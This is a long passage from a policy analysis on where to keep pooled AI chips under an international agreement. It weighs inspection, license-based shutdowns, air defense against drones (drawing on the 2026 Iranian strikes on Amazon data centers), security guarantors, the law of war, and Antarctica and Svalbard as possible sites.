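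Inspectors could count Iraq's fuel accurately and still not know what Iraq planned to do before their next visit. With chips, they would have far less time to detect misuse. Even if inspectors visited Maren every two weeks, the host could finish a twelve-day run between visits and have every chip back in its usual place. Inspectors could confirm the number of chips on periodic visits, but they would need continuous monitoring to know what the chips were doing.

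From 1994, resident inspectors in North Korea watched a shut-down reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods at Yongbyon, north of the capital. In December 2002 the government broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and they left on the last day of the year. This was public knowledge within days. The agency's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no penalty. North Korea took plutonium from the rods and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The Council then imposed its first sanctions over the country's nuclear program.

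Inspection worked in North Korea, since expelling the inspectors gave an unmistakable warning almost four years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments couldn't agree on how to use that time. They also feared a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. A country hosting the chips could create a similar fear if it had a powerful patron.

### What has to follow a warning

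A warning is useful only if it arrives while there is still time to act and somebody is ready to act on it. The Security Council would be a poor choice to respond, because Russia can veto any resolution about Zaporizhzhia, and the United States and China could each veto one about a chip site.

The parties could instead agree on the response before any chips arrived. If inspectors reported a seizure or lost access to a hall, the outside authority would stop renewing the chips' licenses, the grid operator would cut the power, and the banks would release the host's deposit to the injured parties. Losing contact with the inspectors should trigger the same response, since a careful attacker would take their phones first. The renewal codes would have to stay abroad so that no one could force an inspector to hand them over.

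The licenses would have to be short. In about three hours, Maren's chips could reach the ceiling on computation that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. A week-long license would let a patron use more than fifty times that amount before the chips stopped.

Short licenses would cause false alarms, because a storm or a ship's anchor could break the undersea cable and stop every chip on the island. At the Carnegie model's prices, a day's stoppage would cost Maren's tenants about $10 million. They could insure against that and restart the chips when the cable worked again. A mistaken bombing would be far worse, so nothing beyond switching the chips off should be automatic.

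## Can a small host protect the site from attack?

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Both countries are small and rich and have American air defenses. Their experience suggests that a small country could stop saboteurs and most cheap drones, but not a sustained attack by a larger neighbor, let alone one by the United States or China.

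### What Iran hit

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit its buildings and caused sparks and fire. About 60 Amazon services in the region went down. On 2 March Amazon confirmed on its status page that drones had hit two sites in the UAE and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*).

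The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage. Banks, payment services and delivery apps had outages.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon would not comment. Kahn notes that the US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it isn't publicly known whether the strikes affected that work.

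Amazon warned from the start that repairs would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran struck again in Bahrain on 1 April, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, but Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) included no confirmation from Amazon or either government.

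On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three zones in the UAE. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon had tried every way of recovering customer data in Bahrain and will give its next update on operations there in early 2027. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some data is permanently lost.

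Amazon plans for the loss of a building by dividing each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometers of each other, so that one can take over from another (Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*). This protects against a fire or a flood, but Iran could reach every zone. Bahrain is only about 50 kilometers long, and spreading chips around a country of that size would give them little protection from long-range drones.

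Most of Amazon's Bahrain customers saved their work by moving it to another country before the second zone failed. The parties to a chip agreement could not rely on this, because they would need to protect the physical machines.

### Easy to disable and hard to hide

A data center depends on equipment that stands outdoors or on the roof. Transformers lower the voltage of grid power, chillers carry away heat, and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. An attacker can stop the chips by breaking any of this equipment that has no working backup. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. The usual fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground.

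A strike of this kind disables the chips without necessarily destroying them. It would interrupt a breakout for a few weeks or months, but a patron could then bring in new chillers or fly the chips home. To end the danger, a rival would have to hit the halls that hold the chips, which takes more weapons and probably kills more staff.

Hiding the site isn't practical. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, the large campus under construction near Abu Dhabi, and warned that it was a potential target. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted. Pooled chips would be even easier to find, since the agreement would require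 owners to declare where the chips are.

The UAE had planned to put 5 GW of data centers on one 26-square-kilometer campus. Sources told Reuters that it will now probably spread most of them around the country, and officials are considering blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, extra cooling and air defenses. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was going ahead as planned and the details were under continuous review.

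Spreading the buildings out makes sense for a company that wants to survive a war, but it works against the purpose of pooling, because each site needs its own team of inspectors and its own garrison. Several large campuses in different countries would probably be better than many small ones in the same country.

### What air defense would cost

Iran launched 1,422 drones and 246 missiles at the UAE alone between 1 and 8 March, according to *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of the drones were Shaheds, cheap, slow aircraft that fly into a target and explode.

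A Shahed drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot PAC-3 MSE, the American interceptor that many Gulf states rely on, costs $3.8 million, according to the radio station WHMI. Sharov (2026) writes in *Exporting Combat Experience* that the Gulf monarchies fired about 800 Patriot missiles in the first three days. At $3.8 million each, those missiles cost about $3 billion. After five weeks, the monarchies had used some 80 percent of their PAC-3 stocks.

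Suppose an attacker sends 500 Shahed drones at Maren, the invented island state. The UAE faced about that many every three days. At $35,000 each, the drones would cost $17.5 million. Firing one Patriot missile at each drone would cost $1.9 billion, which is nearly three years of Maren's military budget if it spends 2 percent of its $35 billion economy on defense.

Ukraine has found a cheaper way to stop Shaheds, by hitting them with small interceptor drones. CSIS gives a price of $2,000 to $4,000 and cites Ukrainian officials who put the success rate above 60 percent. ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the Missile Math* reports a claim by Ukrainian operators that they can hit 97 percent. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the share of Shaheds that get through is:

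(1 − success rate)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of interceptors available for each one. At $3,000 per interceptor, Maren's choices look like this:

| Interceptors per Shahed | Cost ($ million) | Shaheds that get through at 60% | Shaheds that get through at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 200 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 80 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 32 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |

Maren could easily afford the interceptors. It would have more trouble finding enough trained operators and keeping radars and software up to date as drones change every few months. The lower success rate is safer to plan with, since operators and sellers have reason to exaggerate. Even five Shaheds could shut the site down if they hit the right chillers.

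Interceptor drones also don't stop ballistic missiles, which is what Patriots are for. A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, which is a lot for Maren but only about 2 percent of the price of a one-gigawatt data center, so the owners could pay for it. Buying the missiles quickly would be harder. In 2026 the Pentagon made a deal to raise production of PAC-3 MSE missiles from 600 to 2,000 a year, but Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) concludes that for now there are not enough air defenses to meet demand.

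American missiles also come with political conditions. Sharov points out that Congress reviews major arms exports and that Washington sets rules on how buyers may use the weapons. A host that used American interceptors to protect Chinese chips would depend on Washington to keep supplying the interceptors during a crisis with China. European or South Korean systems would avoid part of this problem.

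Maren could not keep out the United States or China, however much it spent. Either could attack with stealth aircraft or submarine-launched cruise missiles, and keep attacking until Maren ran out of interceptors. Air defenses would still help against weaker states and armed groups. They would also stop some attacks that a great power might hope to deny responsibility for, such as a few dozen drones launched from an unmarked cargo ship. If only a large, open attack could succeed, everyone would know who did it.

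Attackers can also launch drones from inside the country. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones it had hidden in trucks. Maren's police would need to check trucks and shipping containers long before they reached the site.

Strong air defenses make sense only for neutral custody, since mutually assured compute destruction requires chips that the rival can destroy.

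### What a host cannot promise

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines these dangers from an American point of view. Besides physical attack, it covers spying, sabotage, local laws that could force a company to hand over data or change its operations, and dependence on hosts that could use the data centers as leverage in a dispute. It considers which chips and which kinds of work can safely go to which countries, and does not conclude that the United States should keep everything at home.

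The paper comes at the start of a nine-month research project and leaves most of its questions unanswered. Its most relevant point for a siting agreement is that no deal with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the chips. A host can promise not to seize them and agree to forfeit money if it does, but it can't promise that no one else will fire missiles at them.

Brookings also warns that if many of the slow-to-replace training clusters ended up abroad, the United States might have to make new commitments to defend them, as has happened to some extent with Taiwan and its chip factories. A small host might welcome a powerful protector, but the other rival would have to accept that protector's forces near its own chips.

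### Qatar and its protector

A security guarantee is a promise by one state to help defend another. Qatar's experience shows that even a close relationship with a great power can do little against air strikes. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, Al Udeid Air Base, which is outside Doha and houses about 10,000 troops.

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. Iran gave warning beforehand, American and Qatari defenses shot down nearly all the missiles, and nobody was hurt. Iran attacked Qatari territory because the base was there, although Qatar had taken no part in the bombing.

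On 9 September Israel, a close American partner, bombed a building in Doha where leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas were discussing an American ceasefire proposal. The leaders survived, but the strike killed five other Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. The American base in Qatar didn't deter Israel, which had good reason to think that American troops would not fire on its aircraft.

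President Trump responded with an executive order, which the White House published on 1 October. Under the order, the United States will treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and will respond with measures that may include military force. The mention of infrastructure is valuable to a country that wants to protect a data center. But the Senate did not approve the promise as a treaty, and a later president can cancel it by signing another order.

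Five months later, Iran attacked Qatar again. CSIS reports repeated strikes aimed at Al Udeid and at civilian aviation facilities nearby, although Qatar had been mediating between the United States and Iran. Iran also hit ports in Oman, another country that tries to stay on good terms with both sides. On 7 March Iran's president apologized to the neighboring states and promised to stop unless Iran was attacked from their territory. Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* reports that the strikes continued.

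The guarantee probably failed because the United States was already bombing Iran and had little left to threaten. A chip host could easily face the same problem, because either rival would be most likely to attack the site during a larger conflict between the two, when a promise of retaliation adds the least deterrence.

Qatar's experience is less discouraging about seizure than about bombing. Iran bombed the country but never tried to land troops there. The American presence could explain that, but so could the distance across the Gulf or Iran's weak navy. American forces have also been in South Korea since its war with the North ended in 1953, and the North has not invaded again. A guarantor that could prevent an invasion but not bombing would still be worth having, because destroyed chips are less dangerous than captured ones.

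### How a guarantor becomes a seizer

A small foreign garrison deters an invasion by making it likely to start a wider war. A thousand soldiers couldn't stop an army, but the army would have to kill or capture them to reach the chips, and the soldiers' government would then find it very hard to stay out. This makes a garrison more convincing than a written promise, which a government can reinterpret after the host has fallen.

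Foreign troops who guard the chips are also well placed to take them. If a thousand American troops guarded Maren's data center, the United States could seize it without an invasion by changing their orders overnight, and Maren's police could not stop them. China would have to consider this risk from the day the troops arrived, and it might respond by keeping missiles ready to hit the site.

Countries that guarantee a small state's security can become a threat to it, as happened in Cyprus. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty guaranteeing its independence and territory. If joint action proved impossible, each could act alone to restore the arrangements the treaty had set up. In July 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup against the president of Cyprus. Turkey invaded five days later, citing its rights under the treaty as the legal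 basis. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkish troops stayed and still occupy more than a third of the island.

A joint guard could reduce the danger. From 1947 to 1987, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took monthly turns guarding Spandau Prison in West Berlin, which held seven senior Nazis and, for the last two decades, only Rudolf Hess. The arrangement lasted through the crises of the Cold War. But a chip site would be more tempting to seize than the prison was, because the chips could help a country win an arms race. Monthly turns would also be a bad idea there, because each rival would have the site to itself for weeks. American and Chinese guards would have to be there together all the time, with enough guards on each side to raise the alarm and delay the other.

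Troops from countries without advanced AI projects would be less tempted to use the chips, but they would deter attackers less. The host could also tell them to leave. In May 1967 a United Nations force withdrew from Egypt at Egypt's request, and war with Israel began less than three weeks later. A siting agreement could require both rivals' consent before the troops left, although a host might see that as an occupation.

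The guarantor could instead keep its forces off the host's territory and promise to come when needed. It would be less able to seize the chips by surprise, and the host would have no foreign base to attract missiles. But it would respond more slowly, which matters a great deal if a patron needs only days to use the chips it has seized. A combination looks best, with a small mixed guard at the gate and stronger forces from both rivals kept equally far away.

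### The argument over remote sites

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to be able to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and they favor putting AI infrastructure far from cities so that an attack would harm few people. Countries keep nuclear missile silos away from large towns for similar reasons. A strike that kills nobody outside the site is also less likely to start a wider war.

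MIRI's draft, which would leave the chips in their owners' countries, does not require sites to be far from populated areas. The case for distance is stronger when chips are pooled in a third country, because the people at risk would be citizens of a state that had done nothing wrong.

But attacking a remote site would also do the attacker less political harm. A president might be more willing to bomb a building in an empty valley than one next to a hospital. Suppose a strike would kill 100 people near a town and 10 at a remote site. Choosing the remote site would then lead to more deaths on average if it made an attack more than ten times as likely. Nobody knows how much more likely an attack would be, but a tenfold increase seems too high, because either rival would risk war with the other by attacking at either location.

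Whether it is good for the site to be easier to attack depends on who controls it. If a patron has captured the chips, the other members want to be able to bomb them without killing thousands of bystanders. But if the host is keeping its promises, an easier target could tempt a nervous rival to strike on a false alarm. A captured site is the worse danger, which favors building the site far from cities, as long as the agreement also gives the rivals good information about what is happening inside.

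Distance also slows help. Fire crews in Bahrain could reach Amazon's building quickly, while guards at a remote site might wait hours for reinforcements. Remote places are also where governments can most easily seize a little territory without a war. These problems are worst at polar sites, where weather can stop rescuers for days.

A site far from cities can still be close to possible attackers. The UAE and Bahrain are at most a few hundred kilometers from Iran. A Shahed drone can probably fly about 2,000 kilometers, so an island farther than that from any hostile coast would be safe from most cheap drones, except those launched from ships. The United States or China could still hit it with long-range weapons. A sensible compromise would be a campus a few tens of kilometers from a modest town, with an airport nearby and no hostile neighbor within drone range.

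### When a data center is a lawful target

International humanitarian law, which governs how states may fight a war, has no special rule for data centers. The usual test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at that time. China has joined this treaty. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, but most governments accept the test as binding on every state.

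An ordinary commercial data center is a civilian building. It can become a lawful target if an army uses it to plan attacks or analyze intelligence, even if banks use it too. The attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how far to count indirect harm, such as a hospital losing its records.

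The strikes on Amazon are hard to judge because nobody has shown what the buildings were used for. If they were used for American intelligence work, Iran could argue that they met the test. But attackers must do everything feasible to check a target before they strike. If Iran bombed the Bahrain site to find out what role it played, as the Fars statement seems to say, it struck before making that check.

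A host could improve its position by banning military work on the pooled chips and letting inspectors confirm the ban. It should also consider carefully where to put its defenses, because in a war that involved Maren, a Patriot battery would be a lawful target in its own right, and an attacker aiming at one beside the data center could easily hit both. The law of war also requires governments to keep military targets away from densely populated areas where they can, and forbids them to use civilians as a shield. Choosing a city site because the residents would deter an attack could break those rules once the chips had a military use.

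In peacetime, the United Nations Charter allows a strike on the site only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and a forbidden training run is not an armed attack. A frightened government might claim that it had to strike before an attack came, but many other governments would reject that claim.

The host could agree in advance to let the other members disable the site after a confirmed breach. It should insist that the agreement allow them only to cut the power or destroy the chips and then leave. Turkey cited its treaty rights as a guarantor when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and its troops are still there.

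If a patron captured the site during a war and began military work there, the chips would lose their civilian protection. The other rival could then lawfully bomb the halls, as long as it took care to spare civilians and the expected harm to them was not excessive.

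## Could Antarctica or Svalbard hold the chips?

Treaties reserve Antarctica and the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard for peaceful use, and Svalbard already has a vault where governments store seeds. Neither place could run more than a few thousand chips without a new power system. Svalbard could store switched-off chips, but its treaty did little to protect it in the Second World War. Antarctica has no government to guard stored chips.

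### A continent without a host

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). China joined in 1983. The treaty covers the area south of 60 degrees south latitude.

Seven of the twelve countries claim parts of Antarctica, and Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty freezes their claims. Countries don't have to give up their claims or recognize anyone else's, but they may not make new claims or enlarge old ones. Nothing they do in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen their case. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the United States and Russia each maintain a "basis of claim", which leaves them free to make a claim if the treaty ends.

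Chips in Antarctica would have no host state that could seize or sell them. The country that ran the station would control them instead. Two countries could run a station together, as France and Italy have done at Concordia Station since 2005. But if the United States and China shared a station and the American staff locked out the Chinese staff in midwinter, there would be no local police to call, and bad weather could keep help away for weeks.

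Soldiers almost certainly couldn't guard the site either, because Article I of the Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, fortifications, maneuvers and weapons tests. It does let armed forces support research and other peaceful work, so air force planes could deliver the chips. The treaty doesn't mention civilian guards.

The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rules are much stronger. Each consultative party may send observers anywhere at any time, and they can enter every station and check ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. The consultative parties are the original signatories and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. By contrast, Russian troops kept inspectors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant out of parts of the turbine halls.

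However, the right to enter a building doesn't include the right to see what its computers are doing. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in Madrid in 1991, gives observers access only to the records that the protocol itself requires. Their reports go to the inspected country for comment, then to all the parties and to a meeting that is normally held once a year. If the site held as many chips as Maren, the invented island state, a forbidden twelve-day training run could end months before that meeting.

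It is also unclear who could punish someone who misused the chips. Under the Antarctic Treaty, observers, exchanged scientists and their staff answer only to their own countries. The treaty doesn't settle who has jurisdiction over anyone else, and only requires governments to consult each other if they disagree. If a Chinese technician disabled the locks at an American station on land that New Zealand claims, all three governments could assert jurisdiction. The treaty has no rules on who may hold or remove disputed equipment, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute under it only if every country involved consents.

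The treaty has nevertheless survived a war between two of its members. Britain and Argentina claim some of the same Antarctic land, and in 1982 they fought over the Falkland Islands. The last Argentine surrender was on an island about 60 kilometers north of the treaty area, but neither country took the fighting into that area. This is encouraging, although neither had anything there that could have helped it win the war, as a large stock of chips might have.

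### Who could stop a data center from being built

The Madrid Protocol makes Antarctica a natural reserve "devoted to peace and science" and gives priority to research, but it also allows other activities, such as tourism. A country that wanted to build a data center there would first have to assess the environmental effects.

A project with more than a "minor or transitory" impact needs a comprehensive evaluation, and a large data center with its own power plant would surely need one. The country publishes a draft, and the other parties have 90 days to comment. The draft must also reach the protocol's environmental committee at least 120 days before the next consultative meeting.

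The Antarctic Treaty meeting can criticize the project but can't veto it. Its review can delay a decision by up to 15 months, after which the country proposing the project decides for itself. That country must publish its final environmental evaluation at least 60 days before work starts, so the whole process could take about 17 months, compared with the 120 days that MIRI's draft agreement would give governments to gather their chips.

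The assessment rules don't apply in emergencies involving human life, the environment, or "equipment and facilities of high value". A government in a hurry might try to claim this exemption for chips. The other parties would probably object, since the government would have chosen to move the chips to Antarctica.

Opponents could also take a dispute over an environmental assessment to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal if 12 months of talks fail. Either side can do this without the other's consent, unlike in disputes under the main treaty.

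Special rules for a chip site, such as continuous monitoring or a joint guard, would be harder to get through the Antarctic system. Measures take effect only when all the consultative parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved them, and changing the treaty normally takes unanimous agreement. In 2022 China alone blocked special protection for emperor penguins. Russia, India or any other consultative party could likewise block rules for a chip site. The United States and China could write the rules into their own agreement instead, but those rules wouldn't bind anyone else.

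### A reactor at McMurdo Station

In 1962 the US Navy started a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo, Antarctica's largest station, to reduce the diesel it had to ship there. The reactor produced about 1.8 MW of electricity, enough to run 1,200 H100-equivalents at 1.5 kW each. Maren's 100,000 would need more than eighty such reactors.

The reactor was also unreliable, with more than 400 malfunctions in ten years. The navy shut it down in 1972 after finding a coolant leak and possible cracks from corrosion. Article V of the treaty allows reactors but bans the disposal of radioactive waste, so the navy shipped the reactor and thousands of tonnes of contaminated rock and soil back to the United States. The cleanup took until 1979.

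A modern reactor would probably work better, but it would still need specialist crews, spare parts and a way to ship its waste off the continent. McMurdo went back to diesel, most of which arrives on a tanker once a year. No undersea cable reaches Antarctica, so remote owners and inspectors would have to connect by satellite.

### Svalbard belongs to Norway, on conditions

Svalbard lies about halfway between mainland Norway and the North Pole. Unlike Antarctica, it has a government. *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) recognizes Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" there but limits how Norway may use it.

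Article 3 of the Svalbard Treaty gives the citizens of every party equal access to the islands and an equal right to do business there, as long as they follow local law. The parties include the United States, China, Russia and North Korea. Zinsli reports in PolarJournal that the UAE became the 49th party in April 2026. Nobody needs a visa, although Norway can turn people away for reasons other than nationality.

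Equal rights could complicate a siting agreement. If Norway let American and Chinese companies run a data center, an Indian company could ask to run one next door. Norway would have a fairly strong answer. *Frameworks and policy instruments*, a chapter of the Norwegian government's 2024 white paper on Svalbard, says Norway may regulate or ban an activity as long as it doesn't discriminate by nationality. The chapter also says that the state owns 98.75 percent of the land and that nobody may use state land without the trade ministry's consent.

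Article 7 lets Norway expropriate property for public use if it pays proper compensation. At Nvidia's prices, a site of Maren's size would cost about $8 billion. Norway could easily afford that, since its sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion. That wealth would also make Norway unusually hard to bribe.

Under Article 9, Norway may not build fortifications or allow naval bases on Svalbard, and nobody may use the islands for "warlike purposes". The Norwegian government holds that defensive measures are still lawful and that NATO's promise of collective defense covers the islands. It defines a fortification as a structure reinforced to withstand attack, usually with artillery positions. Blast-resistant halls and air defenses like those the UAE is considering might come close to meeting that definition.

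Norway might regulate chips on Svalbard as it regulates satellite ground stations there. Svalbard has the world's largest commercial ground station for satellites in polar orbit, and armies would find it useful. A 2017 regulation forbids ground stations there from serving purely military satellites or supplying data for military use, and a Norwegian agency supervises the stations. If Norway applied a similar rule to AI chips, China would have to trust a NATO country to enforce it.

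China would have further reasons to hesitate. Norway follows most EU sanctions, which generally apply on Svalbard too, and its export control law has covered the islands since 2021. Norway could therefore stop Chinese chips from leaving without sending anyone into the building.

### The Russian settlement at Barentsburg

Space War puts Svalbard's population at just over 3,000, including about 400 people in the Russian settlements of Barentsburg and Pyramiden. Barentsburg is about 40 kilometers from Longyearbyen, the main Norwegian town. The Russian state company Trust Arktikugol mines coal there and owns land. A guidebook website's page on *The Spitsbergen Treaty* notes that Barentsburg's helicopter fleet has at times been far larger than a mining settlement needs.

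Russia has long disputed how much Norway may decide alone about Svalbard. The Arctic Institute traces one complaint to 1977, when Norway set up a fisheries protection zone around the islands. Russia still claims that Norway had no right to do so without consulting it, although Russian trawlers accept Norwegian inspections and fines.

The quarrels have sharpened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 Norway stopped supplies for Barentsburg at its land border with Russia because of sanctions, and Russia accused it of breaking the Svalbard Treaty. After several weeks the two governments found another way to move the goods. In March 2025 Russia's foreign ministry complained to Norway's ambassador that Norway was drawing the islands into its own and NATO's military planning.

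Russia would almost certainly complain again about a chip site, and could call it a military installation or demand the right to inspect it. If Russia wanted to seize the chips, it already has people, helicopters and a harbor nearby, and Norway has no permanent garrison there. Altman finds that states most often seize places with few inhabitants and no troops, and Svalbard closely matches that description. The main difference is NATO's promise to defend it, and Russia would have to judge whether NATO would go to war over a chip site.

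### Power and cables in Longyearbyen

Longyearbyen grew up around coal, and a coal plant powered it until October 2023. Norway's last mine there closed on 30 June 2025, according to *Frivillig melding om foretakssammenslutning* (2025), a merger filing by Store Norske, the state company that ran the mine. Radio Canada International's *World’s northernmost coal power plant shuts down* (2023) predicted that the mine's closure would leave the Russians with the only working mine and coal plant on the islands.

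Trouble with the new diesel generators led Longyearbyen to borrow others from the Norwegian armed forces in March 2024, according to *Community development and commercial activities in Longyearbyen*, another chapter of the white paper. The town has no power cable to anywhere else. It bought 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 4 megawatts on average.

Svalbard Energi, the local utility, plans a new diesel station for 2028 or 2029. Its *Forhåndsmelding om utredningsprogram* (2026) describes two generators of 6.5 MW each and three fuel tanks that hold 5,550 cubic meters apiece. Even if the town used no power at all, the station could run only a small data center:

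| Power supply | Megawatts | H100-equivalents it could run |
|---|---|---|
| McMurdo's reactor, 1962–1972 | 1.8 | 1,200 |
| Longyearbyen's average use, 2024 | 4 | 2,700 |
| Longyearbyen's planned generators | 13 | 8,700 |
| Maren's data center | 150 | 100,000 |

A liter of diesel yields roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the three full tanks would power Maren's data center for about 18 days.

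Larger power plants can work in the Arctic. Russia has had a floating 70 MW nuclear plant at the port of Pevek since 2019, and two of those would almost be enough for Maren. But the Norwegian government doesn't want Longyearbyen to grow and won't support development that needs major new infrastructure. According to High North News' *Researcher*, nobody should expect a permit for a new research station outside the planned areas either.

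Two undersea fiber-optic cables, which date from 2004 and are expected to last until 2028, link Svalbard to mainland Norway. In January 2022 one was damaged, and the other kept the islands connected. Norwegian police thought human activity had probably caused the damage but closed the case for lack of evidence. Russian trawlers had crossed the cable many times around then. Cutting both cables would leave a data center's owners and remote inspectors with only satellite links.

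### What the treaty did in the Second World War

Germany had joined the Svalbard Treaty before it occupied mainland Norway in 1940. At first it left the islands alone, and the mines kept sending coal to the occupied mainland. In August 1941, about 650 Canadian, British and Norwegian troops landed without a fight. They evacuated nearly 3,000 people, most of them Soviet miners, and set fire to about 450,000 tonnes of coal to keep it from Germany.

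The Germans then set up weather stations, because weather observations from Svalbard helped them forecast conditions in Europe and on the Allied convoy routes to Russia. In May 1942, German aircraft attacked two ships carrying about 80 Norwegians who had come to reoccupy the mines, and killed more than a dozen of them. The survivors stayed, and the Allies sent reinforcements. In September 1943, the battleships *Tirpitz* and *Scharnhorst* arrived with nine destroyers, shelled Longyearbyen and Barentsburg, and wrecked much of both settlements in a single morning.

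The ban on warlike use therefore failed as soon as the islands became useful in a war. It had also left them without defenses, so both sides could land almost at will. The Allied raid of 1941 resembles what Plan A expects data center staff to do to their chips. The raiders were able to take more than a week because no German force came to stop them.

Norway also faced pressure over Svalbard from an ally, the Soviet Union. In November 1944 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told his Norwegian counterpart that the treaty should be scrapped. He wanted Bear Island, the southernmost part of Svalbard, and joint control of the rest. Soviet troops had just entered northern Norway to drive out the Germans, so Norway couldn't simply refuse. It negotiated until the danger had passed, and its parliament rejected the demand in 1947. Norway kept the islands, though the treaty hadn't prevented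 the Soviet demand.

### Why a seed vault is a poor model

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened near Longyearbyen in 2008. It holds more than 1.3 million crop seed samples at −18°C, deep inside a mountain. Norway owns the building, but the gene banks that send the seeds still own them. The boxes stay sealed, and only the depositor can ask for them back.

A research center that had kept its seeds near Aleppo, in Syria, made the first withdrawal from the Svalbard seed vault in 2015. The civil war had cut the center off from its own gene bank, but it had stored copies of most of its collection in the vault. Norway returned about 38,000 samples, as it had promised. The center used them to grow new seed in Lebanon and Morocco, and began sending fresh copies back to Svalbard in 2017.

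The promise was easy to keep because the seeds in the vault are duplicates, so a thief would gain little and a depositor normally has the originals at home. Chips are scarce and expensive, and have no backup copies. Stolen chips could be used at once in any data center with room for them.

A gene bank can withdraw its own seeds from the Seed Vault whenever it likes without leaving anyone else worse off. If the United States could withdraw its chips as freely, the chip store would do nothing to prevent a breakout. Both rivals would therefore have to approve every withdrawal, so neither would have the control over its own property that makes the Seed Vault attractive to depositors.

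Seeds also need the cold, which can keep many kinds alive for decades. Chips keep well enough in a dry warehouse at room temperature, and they become outdated in a few years wherever they are.

Water is a greater danger to chips than warmth. In October 2016, heavy rain and melting permafrost sent water into the seed vault's entrance tunnel, where it froze. The water didn't reach the seeds, but the news caused alarm in May 2017, and Norway spent more than 100 million kroner on a watertight tunnel and other repairs. The Norwegian government says in *Svalbard*, the white paper's opening chapter, that temperatures on the archipelago are rising five to seven times faster than the global average.

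### Storing chips at the poles

Running a large pool of chips isn't realistic in either place, because the builder would have to bring in a power system many times larger than anything there now. Storing the chips without running them avoids that problem. In Antarctica, storing them in an existing building might not require the comprehensive environmental evaluation.

Antarctica would still be a poor place to keep the chips. In winter, inspectors often couldn't reach them within the twelve hours that Scher and colleagues suggest. The United States also has the largest air transport operation on the continent, so it could probably remove the chips more easily than China could.

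Svalbard is better on both counts. It has police and courts, and regular flights from the mainland would let inspectors get there the same day. Space isn't a serious problem. The Seed Vault's three halls would hold only about 27,000 chips at the spacing assumed earlier for stored racks, but Norway could build a larger store or perhaps convert a closed mine.

A thief could use the airport just as easily to fly the chips out. It can handle about six arrivals and six departures a day, so the 21 flights needed to remove 100,000 chips in their servers would take four days. Norwegian police might be able to block the runway with trucks, but they couldn't hold it for long against soldiers.

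A warehouse on the Norwegian mainland would have the same government and courts as one on Svalbard. It would be closer to the Norwegian army, with no Russian settlement nearby, and Norway could fortify it without breaking a treaty. China would object to a NATO host in either place. Svalbard's treaty adds a promise of peaceful use, but it also gives Russia grounds to complain and makes the chips harder to defend.

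## Would chips in orbit or on the seabed be harder to seize?

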